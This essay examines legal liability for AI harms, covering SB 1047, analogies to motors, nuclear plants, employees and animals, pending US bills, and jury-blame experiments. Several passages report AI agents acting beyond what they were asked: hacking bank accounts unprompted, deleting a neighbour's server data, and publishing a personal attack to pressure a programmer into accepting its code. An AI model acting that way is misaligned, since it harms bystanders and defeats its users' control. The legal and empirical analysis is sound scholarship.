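Car makers can't guarantee that nobody will crash, but they can still be liable if they neglect a sensible precaution. An American judge, Learned Hand, put the idea into a formula in 1947. Leaving out a precaution is careless if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of taking it, P is the probability of harm that it would remove, and L is the size of the loss.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new model has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a disaster that costs $10 billion. One safeguard costs $20 million and halves the chance to 1 in 200. It is worth 0.005 × $10 billion, or $50 million, so a developer that leaves it out is careless. A further safeguard costs $200 million and halves the chance again. It is worth only $25 million, so reasonable care doesn't require it. A rule of this kind doesn't require a developer to guarantee that no disaster will happen,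 so one that installs only the first safeguard has complied even if the disaster then happens.

Ng says in TIME that liability for other people's misuse would put a motor maker in "an impossible situation", and in his letter that motor makers would close down or make motors too tiny to be useful. That is a good prediction about a law that makes them pay for every bomb built with their motors, but it doesn't apply to a law that requires reasonable care. His complaint was fairer when he first made it, because earlier versions of the bill required "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe. The legislature didn't change this to "reasonable care" until August 2024.

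A better version of the objection is that nobody knows what numbers to put in the formula. Engineers have over a century of experience with motors, but a developer releasing a new model may have no idea whether the chance of disaster is 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000. After a disaster, a jury may decide that any precaution the developer skipped was an obvious one, and then the duty of reasonable care works much like a guarantee. SB 1047 partly addressed this by telling courts to compare developers with each other. That protects a company from an eccentric jury, but it protects the public less if the whole industry is careless, which may be why the bill called the comparison "relevant but not conclusive". The Argument's *We need to be able to sue AI companies* is more optimistic, arguing that fear of liability would give companies a motive to agree on a standard before they release powerful models.

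### Is a chatbot a motor or a blender?

Ng credits the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor with the point that safety depends on use. The Berkman Klein Center's *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) quotes them comparing a model that nobody can misuse to "a computer that can't be used for bad things". They are clearly right about some harms. An email asking a customer to update her payment details may be routine or part of a fraud, and a model that drafts it can't distinguish the two cases.

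Other dangers depend more on the model. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) explains that safety engineers traditionally assess a system in the setting where people will use it, such as a self-driving car on certain roads in certain weather. Work on the most advanced models tends to look at abilities that matter in any setting, such as evading human control or explaining how to make bombs. SB 1047's critical harms mostly depend on such abilities, which the model has whatever product a company builds around it. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, sensibly concludes that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the system around it.

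The motor is a convenient example for Ng because it adds little to what makes a bomb deadly. The explosive adds much more, and governments regulate explosives directly, before anyone makes anything with them. They also regulate some engines. The US aviation regulator certifies jet engines separately from the aircraft that carry them, because an engine that fails in flight is dangerous in any aircraft. So "regulate the use, not the component" is a reasonable rule for components that are harmless by themselves, but before applying it to advanced models, we would have to know whether they are harmless by themselves.

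A motor maker can still be liable for a defective product if its motor overheats and sets fire to the blender. American courts generally don't hold the maker of a sound component liable when somebody else builds a dangerous product with it, unless the maker took a substantial part in designing that product. An AI developer that tailors its model to a customer's app could lose the same protection.

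Ng's distinction also gives OpenAI very little defense in the suits over ChatGPT. His letter defines applications as versions of a technology designed for particular customers' needs, and his TIME article lists "a helpful chatbot" among the things people can build with AI. By his account, ChatGPT is a blender, and OpenAI makes both the blender and its motor. Someone who accepts his whole argument can still think OpenAI should be held responsible for how its chatbot talks to suicidal teenagers.

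The Argument's article, which appeared with a poll showing wide support for liability, reaches much the same conclusion by attacking the comparison itself. It calls the motor analogy "a bit absurd", because a consumer chatbot results from thousands of design decisions, which a company can make more or less responsibly, and because people use it in place of human judgement, sometimes a professional's. A motor can't give advice, which matters because it bears on whether the help is fitted to one person's plan and whether it affects what that person decides. The article also says that companies can't claim to be designing a godlike superintelligence and then tell a court that it's just like a laptop. That is a fair criticism of their advertising, but the boasts don't show what the companies have actually built.

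The reply is stronger for the chatbot suits than for SB 1047. The bill's duty of care concerned mass casualties and comparable disasters, so a company would not have breached it by ignoring signs that its chatbot might encourage a suicide, although the article suggests that the Attorney General could have sued if the chatbot then talked someone into it. A biologist who misuses a model to make a weapon may have decided to do so long before consulting it. In that case, the model's ability to supply knowledge he lacks matters more than its ability to influence his judgement.

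Erie Meyer, a former chief technologist of the federal consumer finance regulator, thinks that arguments about what kind of thing AI is mainly suit the companies. In *It's Time to Hold AI Companies Liable*, Meyer (2026) points out that the case against the tobacco industry depended less on how a cigarette works than on the fact that executives knew the danger and hid it. What the manufacturer knew would matter for a motor too. If its own tests showed that one model was ideal for bombs, and it sold that model to anybody without hesitation, it would get little sympathy for arguing that motors are a general-purpose technology.

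### Hosted models and published weights

A motor maker loses control of a motor once it leaves the factory, but the developer of a *hosted* model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, keeps control because the model runs on computers that the developer owns or rents.

Control after the sale isn't enough to justify blame. An electricity company supplies its customers continuously and can disconnect them, yet we don't blame it when somebody uses a power drill to break into a bank. The company doesn't know what the drill is being used for, and could find out only by searching people's homes. The developer of a hosted chatbot has both control and the user's messages. Developers often have less information when another company builds an app on their hosted model, because they may see the messages without knowing what the app does with the answers.

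Some developers instead publish a model's *weights*, the numbers set by training that determine how the model responds. Anyone with suitable computers can then run a copy, retrain it and remove its safeguards. Meta, which had published the weights of its main models, objected to SB 1047, arguing that generative AI involves "many different actors" (quoted in The Argument), so responsibility should not necessarily lie with the company that trained the model. The Argument accepts this when a user has made massive changes to a model on their own computer, but replies that nearly everyone uses AI through a website or app owned by the company that made the model and wholly controls it.

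The table compares the motor maker with both kinds of developer.

| Question | Motor maker | Developer of a hosted chatbot | Developer that publishes weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Would the harm have happened anyway? | Usually; there are plenty of motors | Depends on what the model adds to public sources | The same, but other published models may do as well |
| 2. Did a free and informed act come between? | Yes, the bomb builder's | Yes if someone misuses it, but not if it acts unprompted | Often two: one person strips the safeguards and another does the harm |
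| 3. What did the maker know or foresee? | That some motors end up in weapons | Its test results, and whatever its monitoring picks up | Its test results, but nothing about individual users |
| 4. Was the help general or fitted to a plan? | General | Often fitted to the user's questions | General when published, though each copy can fit its answers to its user |
| 5. Did the maker keep control? | No | Yes | Not over copies on other people's computers |
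| 6. Does it change the user's judgement or will? | No | Sometimes, according to the suits | Possibly, depending on who has altered it |
| 7. Did it fail, or work as designed? | It worked | Depends on whether its safeguards held | Hard to say once somebody has redesigned it |

The motor fits the last column much better than the middle one, mainly because of the second and fifth rows, but the fit isn't perfect. A motor maker has to give up control of the motors it sells, whereas a developer can host its model instead of publishing the weights. A developer that does publish them can't recall them after a mistake. Losing control therefore excuses the developer from watching users it can't see, but is also a reason to test more carefully before publishing. However, Ng argues that open models let academic researchers find problems in advanced systems and keep a few large companies from dominating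 the industry. These are real benefits, and a court weighing whether a risk was reasonable ought to count them.

SB 1047 made a similar distinction. Its requirement that developers be able to shut down a model covered only the copies they controlled. The duty of reasonable care also covered copies that other people ran or had cheaply modified, although the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) gives the impression that liability had the same limit as the shutdown requirement. Anyone who retrained a model using more than $10 million and enough computing became its developer under the bill and took on the duties. That answers part of Meta's objection, but not the part that worries open developers most, because removing a model's safeguards usually costs far less than $10 million. The bill might not have affected many open developers at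 first. Llama 3.1, the largest model Meta had published by then, took less than half the computing needed to bring it under the bill.

### Nuclear power as a rival comparison

The motor brings to mind a villain who misuses something harmless. People who worry about AI acting on its own often prefer to compare it to a nuclear power station, where a disaster may have no villain at all and may cost more than the company responsible can pay. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, uses this comparison to argue for a particular liability rule, based on the one for the American nuclear industry. It would apply only to events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have, and it has four parts:

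- Liability is *strict*, so victims don't have to prove that the developer was careless.
- It is *exclusive*, so the developer pays and nobody else does.
- It has a cap, which keeps insurance affordable. Trout doubts that raising the cap far above about $200 billion would make anyone more careful.
- Developers must carry insurance.

In the motor example, after the developer has installed the first safeguard, a 1 in 200 chance of a $10 billion disaster remains, which is an expected loss of $50 million. The victims bear that loss under a rule of reasonable care, because the developer has done nothing wrong, but strict liability would shift it to the developer.

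Strict liability might not achieve much without insurance, though. Suppose the developer is worth $2 billion and would go bankrupt if it had to pay more. The first safeguard costs $20 million but reduces the developer's own expected loss by only $10 million, from $20 million to $10 million. A developer that cares only about money won't install it, although it would save the public $50 million. If the developer has to buy insurance for the full $10 billion, and the insurer recognises the safeguard, the premium should fall by about $50 million, which is more than the safeguard costs. Trout adds that the most successful developers may be those that most underestimate the danger, and a premium makes them pay for the risk before they discover their mistake. Insurers would also have reason to inspect developers, as nuclear insurers inspect power stations, and to fund safety research.

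This depends on insurers being able to tell a safe developer from a dangerous one, and they have no record of AI catastrophes to learn from. Trout expects them instead to study how disasters could happen, as nuclear insurers do. But nuclear plants are few, similar and licensed by the government, while AI models change every few months.

The nuclear rule makes the operator of the power station liable, and international treaties generally protect the company that designed the reactor. This distinction usually makes no difference for a hosted model, because the developer is usually also the operator. For published weights, the same rule would make whoever ran the model liable, and that might be a student with no money. Trout would make the developer liable instead, because research on smaller harms suggests that developers can usually prevent harm most cheaply. That may well be the better policy,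 but the reason for it comes from an argument about AI, not from the nuclear comparison.

Strict liability also doesn't imply blame. Someone can believe a developer did everything right and still think it should pay, because it profits from the risk and the victims don't. Ng's complaint that makers can't rule out misuse is a stronger objection to strict liability than to SB 1047, since even a careful developer could owe billions under strict liability.

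### The law in late 2026

California later passed a narrower law, SB 53, also by Wiener. Since January 2026, it has required the largest developers to publish safety plans, follow them and report serious incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. It imposes no general duty of reasonable care, so a developer that follows a poor plan may still comply with the law. New York enacted a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025.

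Other state laws deal with particular uses, as Ng recommended. California lets people sue operators of "companion" chatbots who break its safety rules, which include having a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Texas forbids companies to develop or deploy AI meant to encourage self-harm or crime. The Texas law also protects a company from its penalties when someone else misuses the company's system, so the motor argument is now law in Texas, but only within that statute. The California statute that stops developers from blaming an autonomous AI works against that argument.

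Congress has enacted no general rule on developers' liability, so plaintiffs mostly rely on ordinary state law. The Trump administration seems content with this. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) describes it as embracing legal liability to enforce AI safety, and *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House prefers lawsuits to new rules. But experts told reporters that existing law may not cover "rogue agents", AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves and do something nobody asked for. Lawsuits also come after the damage, and the threat of one has a limited effect on a company that couldn't pay for a catastrophe.

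Several bills would make developers easier to sue:

- The AI LEAD Act would treat AI systems as products. Developers would be liable for defective designs and missing warnings, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* notes that it covers AI components inside larger systems, so it would reach the motor as well as the blender. It would also apply to harm that happened before it passed, as long as the suit began afterwards, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act*.
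- A bill from senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, would make the developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking, in criminal as well as civil courts, as Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reports. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) says that Hawley's call for new regulation puts him at odds with the White House and much of his party.
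- The CLAIM Act, a draft by Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would help third parties sue developers, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. A third party here is someone like Suzanne Adams, who never used the system that allegedly harmed her.

The clearest example of a liability shield is the RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025. It would protect AI developers from civil suits when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses their AI to serve a client, if the developers publish details of how the model works and what it can't do. The bill is based on the idea of the "learned intermediary" in drug law, and would not protect a company whose chatbot is used directly by the public.

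Other drafts would override state AI laws. One from June 2026, by Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte, would do so for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). It would also require safety plans and outside audits nationwide (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, *Frequently Asked Questions Great American AI Act*, 2026). Senate negotiators have discussed a bill that would override state AI laws too, but would give developers a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. They had not published a text when Stan described the bill in September (*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

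Overriding state AI laws would shield developers from suits like the Raines' only if it also removed ordinary negligence and product law, as the 2005 Act largely did for gun makers. Whether it does will depend on how the exceptions are worded. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) says the exceptions in another draft, the Trump America AI Act, may leave considerable room for general state laws such as consumer protection laws. Trahan has worked both on a draft that would override state AI laws and on one that would make developers easier to sue. These aims are compatible, since a legislator can want a single set of safety rules and still want people to be able to sue.

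As of early December 2026, news outlets had not reported Congress passing any of these bills. Democrats won both chambers in November and take over in January. They are preparing bills on independent testing and company liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). But any bill would need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

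## Experiments on how people share out blame

Congress may eventually decide who should pay when an AI system does something nobody asked it to do. Until then, juries will decide some of these cases, and two experiments from 2026 suggest how jurors might assign blame. In both, many participants blamed the AI system itself, which can't pay damages or go to prison.

### Who decided to rob the bank?

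Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, gave 50 people in Britain and the United States a story in which a man, Henry Brown, asks an AI assistant to "generate money quickly". The AI decides by itself to hack into hundreds of bank accounts, and the bank and its clients lose millions. The participants rated Brown and the AI separately on scales from 0 to 100, so they could give both a high rating.

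On average, participants rated the AI at 80.4 and Brown at 42.2 as causes of the loss. For blame, they rated the AI at 78.4 and Brown at 45.0. When participants explained their ratings, 26% of the answers mentioned intent or foresight, 20% autonomy and 18% rule-breaking.

About 160 other people then read one of three versions of the story. In the first, Brown orders the AI to break into the accounts. In the second, he asks only for money, as before. In the third, he asks for nothing but tells the AI that he wants to fund a political campaign. The AI concludes that money would make it more influential and robs the bank for its own ends.

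| Version | Brown as a cause | AI as a cause | Brown's blame | AI's blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown orders the hacking | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| Brown asks for money and the AI chooses hacking | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| The AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |

The AI hacks the same accounts every time, but when Brown orders it to, its rating as a cause falls to 62.2 and his rises to 82.0. In an earlier study in which one human told another to do something harmful, people generally saw the one who did it as more of a cause. So people seem to treat an AI under orders more like a tool, though they still give it 47 out of 100 for blame, which is more than they would give an actual tool.

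In the last row, Brown has only mentioned his ambitions, yet people blamed him as much on average as when he asked for money. The average can mislead here, because the ratings were more spread out than if people had picked numbers at random. This suggests that some people blamed him heavily and others hardly at all. A jury might find it difficult to agree on a verdict in such a case.

### Swapping the human and the AI

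In the next experiment, which had 160 participants, the AI gave the instruction and Brown did the hacking. The table compares the ratings for causing the loss with those from the original stories.

| Instruction | Human instructs, AI hacks | AI instructs, human hacks |
|---|---|---|
| "Break into the accounts" | Human 82, AI 62 | Human 84, AI 56 |
| "Make money" | Human 51, AI 80 | Human 93, AI 27 |

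When the instruction was explicit, the human got the higher rating whether he gave it or carried it out. Whoever chose to hack the bank got the higher rating when the instruction was vague. People also always rated a human above an AI in the same role. For example, a man who thought of the hacking himself got 93, and an AI that did the same got 80.

Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI as less free than a human to depart from its instructions. That was a reasonable view of older software, but chatbots now refuse requests all the time, as OpenAI says ChatGPT did with the Tumbler Ridge shooter. If a model could have refused to rob a bank and didn't, the fault may lie with the company that trained it, which none of these stories mentioned. (The swapped stories are also rather odd. They describe an AI that wants money for its own political campaign, and some people may not have taken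 that seriously.)

### Adding a careless developer

A fourth experiment brought in the developer. In one version Brown orders the hacking, and the developer had already found in testing that the AI could suggest ways to attack banks but released it anyway to beat competitors. In the other, Brown asks for money and goes shopping, and the developer had not tested the AI properly. The average ratings for blame were:

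| Version | Brown | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown orders the hacking; the developer ignored its tests | 88 | 49 | 78 |
| Brown asks for money; the developer tested too little | 36 | 68 | 82 |

The first row suggests that a developer can't count on the gun maker's defence. The criminal freely chose to rob a bank, and people still gave the developer a blame score of 78. They blamed the criminal about as much as when the story had no developer in it (88 compared with 87), so people apparently don't think of blame as a fixed amount that two wrongdoers have to divide. However, this developer knew more than most gun makers do, because its own tests had pointed to attacks on banks.

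People also thought the theft could well have happened without Brown, rating the likelihood at 59 out of 100, compared with 24 when nobody had mentioned the developer. Perhaps they reasoned that once a company sells a model like that, somebody will ask it to rob a bank. They didn't blame Brown any less, though, so "it would have happened anyway" may be a weaker excuse with ordinary people than with lawyers.

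In the second row, Brown's blame is 36, down from 50 in the version without a developer. The AI's blame is 68, down from 74, and that small drop could be due to chance. Carro and Lagnado conclude that adding a human to the story takes blame away from the other human but hardly any from the AI.

I would not put much weight on that.

The drop in Brown's rating is barely statistically significant, and the story without a developer also says that Brown wanted money for a political campaign, which may have made him look worse. Compared with the very first story, which mentions neither the campaign nor the developer, Brown's blame falls by 9 points and the AI's by 10, so adding the developer seems to reduce the blame on each by about the same amount. This comparison is rough because only 50 people read the first story. The high ratings for the developer are a much more reliable finding than the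 effect on Brown.

A fifth experiment left the developer out and described the AI as two parts, a language model that made the plan and a tool that carried it out. When Brown had asked only for money, his rating as a cause was 25, about half what it was when the AI was described as a single system. A lawyer defending a user might therefore benefit from describing the AI's parts in detail.

### Tool, employee or animal

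Real AI systems have begun to do harmful things without being asked. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes how, in February 2026, a programmer rejected code that an AI agent had written. The agent then wrote and published a personal attack on him. He thought it was trying to shame him into accepting the code.

Krook argues that criminal law may find nobody responsible when an AI agent chooses an illegal act on its own. In his example, a user tells an agent to "make me lots of money" and it sets up an illegal pyramid scheme. Neither the user nor the developer intended a crime, and the agent is not a legal person. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. Carro and Lagnado think their results are evidence against the idea, because people still blamed humans even when the AI chose the crime. But the gap concerns who deserves blame, and people can blame someone who doesn't deserve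 it. Civil law has a better answer, since negligence doesn't require intent and misbehavior by agents is becoming easier to foresee.

Three familiar comparisons are available for an agent that acts unasked.

If the agent is a tool, it is defective, because tools aren't supposed to start work by themselves, and this suggests that the maker is to blame. *Acting with AI* (2026) applies ordinary product liability only when the AI works as a limited instrument and a defect in it causes the harm. When the AI has taken over much of the planning, the paper draws on the law on independent contractors, who agree to produce a result and decide for themselves how to do it.

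If an AI agent is treated as an employee, its employer is liable for what it does in the course of the job. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that this rule depends on the employer's control over how the employee works, and that the comparison is weaker for an agent that decides whether, when and in what order to act. It may not be much weaker, because surgeons also decide how to operate, and English courts have held hospitals liable for their staff doctors since the mid-twentieth century.

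It is harder to say who the employer is. The person running the agent chooses its tasks, while the developer trained it and may be able to change it. The agent is a bit like a temporary worker from an agency, and in cases involving such workers, courts often ask who controlled the work at the time.

Employment law also distinguishes an employee who does the job badly from one who pursues his own business. If the agent that attacked the programmer was trying to get its code accepted, it looks like the first kind of employee. The AI that robbed a bank to gain influence for itself looks like the second, and an employer would usually not be liable for what the second kind does. But the people in the experiment blamed Brown equally in both cases.

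If we compare an AI agent to an animal, we can ask about its known habits without deciding whether it meant any harm. Under England's Animals Act 1971, the keeper of a tiger is liable for the injuries it causes however careful he was, while a dog's keeper is, roughly, liable only if he knew it was likely to do that sort of harm. The first owner whose agent attacks a stranger online could say he did not know it might. The next owner of the same model would find that harder to say, and so would its developer.

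The first of the seven questions doesn't distinguish between these comparisons, because in each one the harm would probably not have happened without the thing that did it. The table covers the other six.

| Question | Faulty tool | Employee | Animal | AI agent acting unasked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2. Did a free and informed act come between? | No | Yes, but the employer still answers for it | No | Only if an AI's choice counts as one |
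| 3. What did the person in charge know or foresee? | Reported faults | The employee's record | Its species and past behaviour | Test results and earlier incidents |
| 4. Was the help general or fitted to a plan? | General | Fitted to the employer's task | Does not apply | Fitted to the user's task, though the user didn't plan the harm |
| 5. Was there control afterwards? | The owner can put it down | The employer can instruct or dismiss | The keeper can restrain it | The user can stop it, and the developer may be able to change it |
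| 6. Did it change the user's judgement or will? | No | Rarely | No | Usually not, since the user didn't choose the harm |
| 7. Did it fail, or work as designed? | It failed | Does not apply | Does not apply | It failed, unless its design made such conduct likely |

The animal comparison is the most useful for the third question, and the employee comparison for the fourth. But animal law mostly holds the keeper responsible and contains little about breeders. An AI developer also has far more influence over a model's behaviour than a breeder has over a puppy's, and can often change that behaviour after the sale. The faulty tool comparison is probably still the best guide to the developer's share of the blame.

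### Where the AI's share goes

A jury can't make an AI system pay, so any fault it would like to give the AI has to go somewhere else. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, tested where it goes with 199 Americans, all with university degrees, who acted as jurors. They first learned simple versions of the legal tests for carelessness, but-for causation and foreseeability. Each then judged two of four stories about a $100,000 loss:

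- A fan makes fake recordings of an influencer's voice, some with ordinary software and one with AI, and a scammer uses one of them to convince her husband that she has been kidnapped.
- A man passes on an AI's diet plan to a friend and adds his own advice to fast. The friend, who has a kidney condition, ignores the AI's warning to see a doctor and ends up in hospital.
- An editor uploads a friend's unpublished novel to an AI, which later reproduces parts of it for strangers.
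- A restaurant owner asks an AI to fix his slow website, and without asking, it deletes data belonging to a shop that shares his server.

In the first round, the jurors divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the user, the deployer and the AI. Of the 190 who passed a comprehension check on both stories, 69 (36%) gave the AI some fault at least once. Jurors gave the AI some fault in about 40% of verdicts on the novel and 37% on the deleted data, but much less often in the other two stories, where the company had not contributed to the harm. Those who thought of everyday AI systems as having minds were hardly more likely to blame the AI.

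In the second round the jurors learned that the AI was not a legal person and could not bear fault. Three jurors who had given identical verdicts on the novel in the first round changed their verdicts in different ways.

| Verdict | Victim | Deployer | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round, all three jurors | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Second round, juror A | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Second round, juror B | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
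| Second round, juror C | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Juror A gave the AI's whole share to the deployer. Juror B scaled up the remaining shares in proportion, so the deployer's 40 out of 85 became 47%. Juror C gave more to the victim and the user but, surprisingly, less to the deployer.

Nguyen and colleagues call it "blame leakage" when the AI's share of the blame ends up with the victim or the user, and they measure it in two ways. If the deployer should take the AI's whole share, jurors B and C both leaked blame, and blame also leaked in 71 of the 97 verdicts that had blamed the AI (73%). The extra fault went to the user alone in 31 of those verdicts, to the victim alone in 23 and to both in 17. If it is acceptable to scale up the other parties' shares in proportion, only juror C leaked blame, and blame leaked in 26 of 95 verdicts (27%). The second count leaves out two verdicts that had put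 all the fault on the AI, because there were no other shares to scale up.

Whether to use 73% or 27% depends partly on the analogy. An employer takes on an employee's whole share of the blame, so someone who thinks of the AI as the deployer's employee should use 73%. When one of several wrongdoers is bankrupt, American courts more often increase the others' shares in proportion, so someone who thinks of the AI as a bankrupt co-defendant should use 27%.

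Leakage can greatly reduce what the victim recovers. Juror A's verdict would let the author recover up to $90,000, but juror C's only $75,000. If the user had no money and each defendant owed only its own share, the author would get $55,000 from the deployer under A's verdict and $30,000 under C's.

The word "leakage" suggests that the fault originally belonged to the deployer. That seems wrong for the diet and kidnapping stories, but they produced only about a quarter of the 97 verdicts. More seriously, no version of the experiment had a human as the missing party. Jurors might shift fault in the same way if the culprit were an employee who had died. Earlier research that Nguyen and colleagues cite found that jurors in cases against companies hold the company to a higher standard than an individual but are also suspicious of the injured person, so AI may not fully explain how jurors treated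 the victims in this experiment.

### When one percentage point decides the money

Under some American liability rules, a small change in a party's share of fault can greatly change how much a victim receives or a defendant pays. In a few states, a victim who is even 1% at fault gets nothing, while in others a victim gets nothing only if their share is about half or more. Other rules can make a defendant pay another defendant's share too, in some cases if it is at fault at all and in others only if it bears most of the fault.

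Jurors who know about a threshold might adjust their findings to get the result they want. In the third round, a third of the jurors learned only about ordinary proportional rules, and the rest learned about a rule with a threshold. An on-screen calculator showed all jurors what their percentages would mean in dollars. Only 10 of 258 verdicts under a threshold rule crossed the threshold (3.9%), compared with 3 of 131 in the other group (2.3%). Nine of the ten helped the victim. After statistical adjustments, the threshold rules together raised the share of verdicts on the victim's side by 3.9 percentage points (margin of error 0.3 to 7.6). No single rule had a clear effect.

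The few who crossed the threshold didn't admit to doing it for the money. One cut the victim's fault from 50% to 49%, just enough for him to be paid, and called it "a small adjustment". Another raised the deployer's fault from 10% to exactly 51%, based on an assumption that wasn't in the story.

Nguyen and colleagues infer that lawmakers could make careless deployers and users of AI each liable for the whole of a victim's compensation without tempting jurors to invent fault. Their evidence is fairly good, because most of the verdicts that tested this rule started right at its threshold and very few moved. The evidence is weaker for the rule that bars compensation for any victim partly at fault, since fewer than a quarter of the verdicts were close enough to test it. Their proposal would help a victim when the user can't pay, but it wouldn't help the victims in the 23 verdicts where the AI's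 share went to them alone.

### Does it matter how we talk about AI?

In the story about Henry Brown, the AI "took the initiative" and "ultimately decided, autonomously" to hack the bank. Critics worry that such language makes people think of software as a person, and perhaps blame it as they would a person.

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether human-like descriptions of AI change whom people hold responsible for harms. Most of the 815 American participants read seven or eight pages about either chatbots or the systems that recommend films and products. Half of these texts used human-like language, such as "how they think and make the decisions they do", and the other half replaced it with phrases like "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, people ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and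 the AI by how responsible they were for various harms, such as a restaurant's chatbot giving a customer the wrong opening hours.

The language made little or no difference. When the researchers combined the two technologies, the results favoured "no effect" on 12 of 13 measures, including all three rankings of responsibility. For chatbots alone, the results for the user and the AI were inconclusive. A separate group read articles about AI catastrophes, which lowered their opinion of AI's effect on society and their faith in safety testing, but they still ranked the user and the developer much as before.

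This is somewhat reassuring about the bank experiments, where the difference between "he ordered it" and "it decided" probably mattered more than the verbs. But a ranking from 1 to 3 can miss small changes, and one reading session can't show the effect of years of headlines.

### What the polls asked

Public opinion appears much simpler in polls. In a poll by The Argument, 79% of respondents said that companies definitely or probably should be legally liable for their chatbots' advice if following it leads to harm. Trump and Harris voters gave about the same answers. 75% of respondents wanted to hold chatbots that give medical advice to the same standards as licensed professionals, and 73% said the same about financial advice.

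If their answers are taken literally, the 79% support a stricter rule than American negligence law. The question doesn't specify whether the company was careless, whether the user had ignored a warning or whether the advice was good when the chatbot gave it. Some respondents may have assumed the company was careless, and others may want companies to pay regardless. Even The Argument, which favours liability, doesn't want to go as far as the voters, because a chatbot that tells someone to go to the emergency room can save a life.

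People may also answer differently when they have to compare several parties. In Verasight's *Few Americans think platforms are responsible for AI content* (2026), 1,000 adults ranked four parties by their responsibility for harmful political content made with AI. Only 12% ranked the platform hosting the content first, while 34% ranked it third. This doesn't contradict the 79%, because the platform is not the company that built the AI. But it suggests that asking about one company on its own encourages people to blame that company.

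Invented stories have a different weakness because they settle the facts that a trial would dispute. Participants knew for certain that the AI chose to hack the bank and that Brown didn't ask it to. The jury in the Raines' case would have to decide what ChatGPT contributed, after hearing experts who disagree and then deliberating. Polls and experiments are some evidence of how a jury might vote, but they can't show who deserves the blame.

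### The missing experiment

None of these studies tested whether an analogy changes people's verdicts. The closest one looked at responsibility for creating a painting, which is very different from liability for a death. According to *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (2020), people held an AI more responsible for the painting when the researchers described the AI as a human-like agent rather than a tool.

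In *From tools to thieves* (2025), Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues collected nearly 12,000 metaphors for AI from Americans, including a tool, a friend, a thief and a library. People who called AI a thief tended to trust it less. The metaphor may have shaped their opinion, but people who already distrusted AI may equally have chosen an unflattering metaphor. Cheng and colleagues also cite experiments in which people who read about crime as a "virus" favoured rehabilitation more than people who read about it as a "beast". Gerard Steen and colleagues found no such effect in follow-up experiments in 2014.

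A direct test would be fairly easy to run. All participants would read the same account of a shooting and the same chat logs. One group would hear no comparison, and each of the others would hear a lawyer compare the company to a gun maker, a library or an accomplice. If the ratings varied about as much as those for Henry Brown, roughly 140 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference on a 100-point scale.

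The experiment could usefully add groups who also hear the reason for the comparison, such as why people excuse a librarian. If the word "library" alone changed as many verdicts as the reason did, judges would have good grounds for keeping such comparisons out of closing speeches. If verdicts changed only when jurors heard the reason, they would be using the analogy much as a careful lawyer would.
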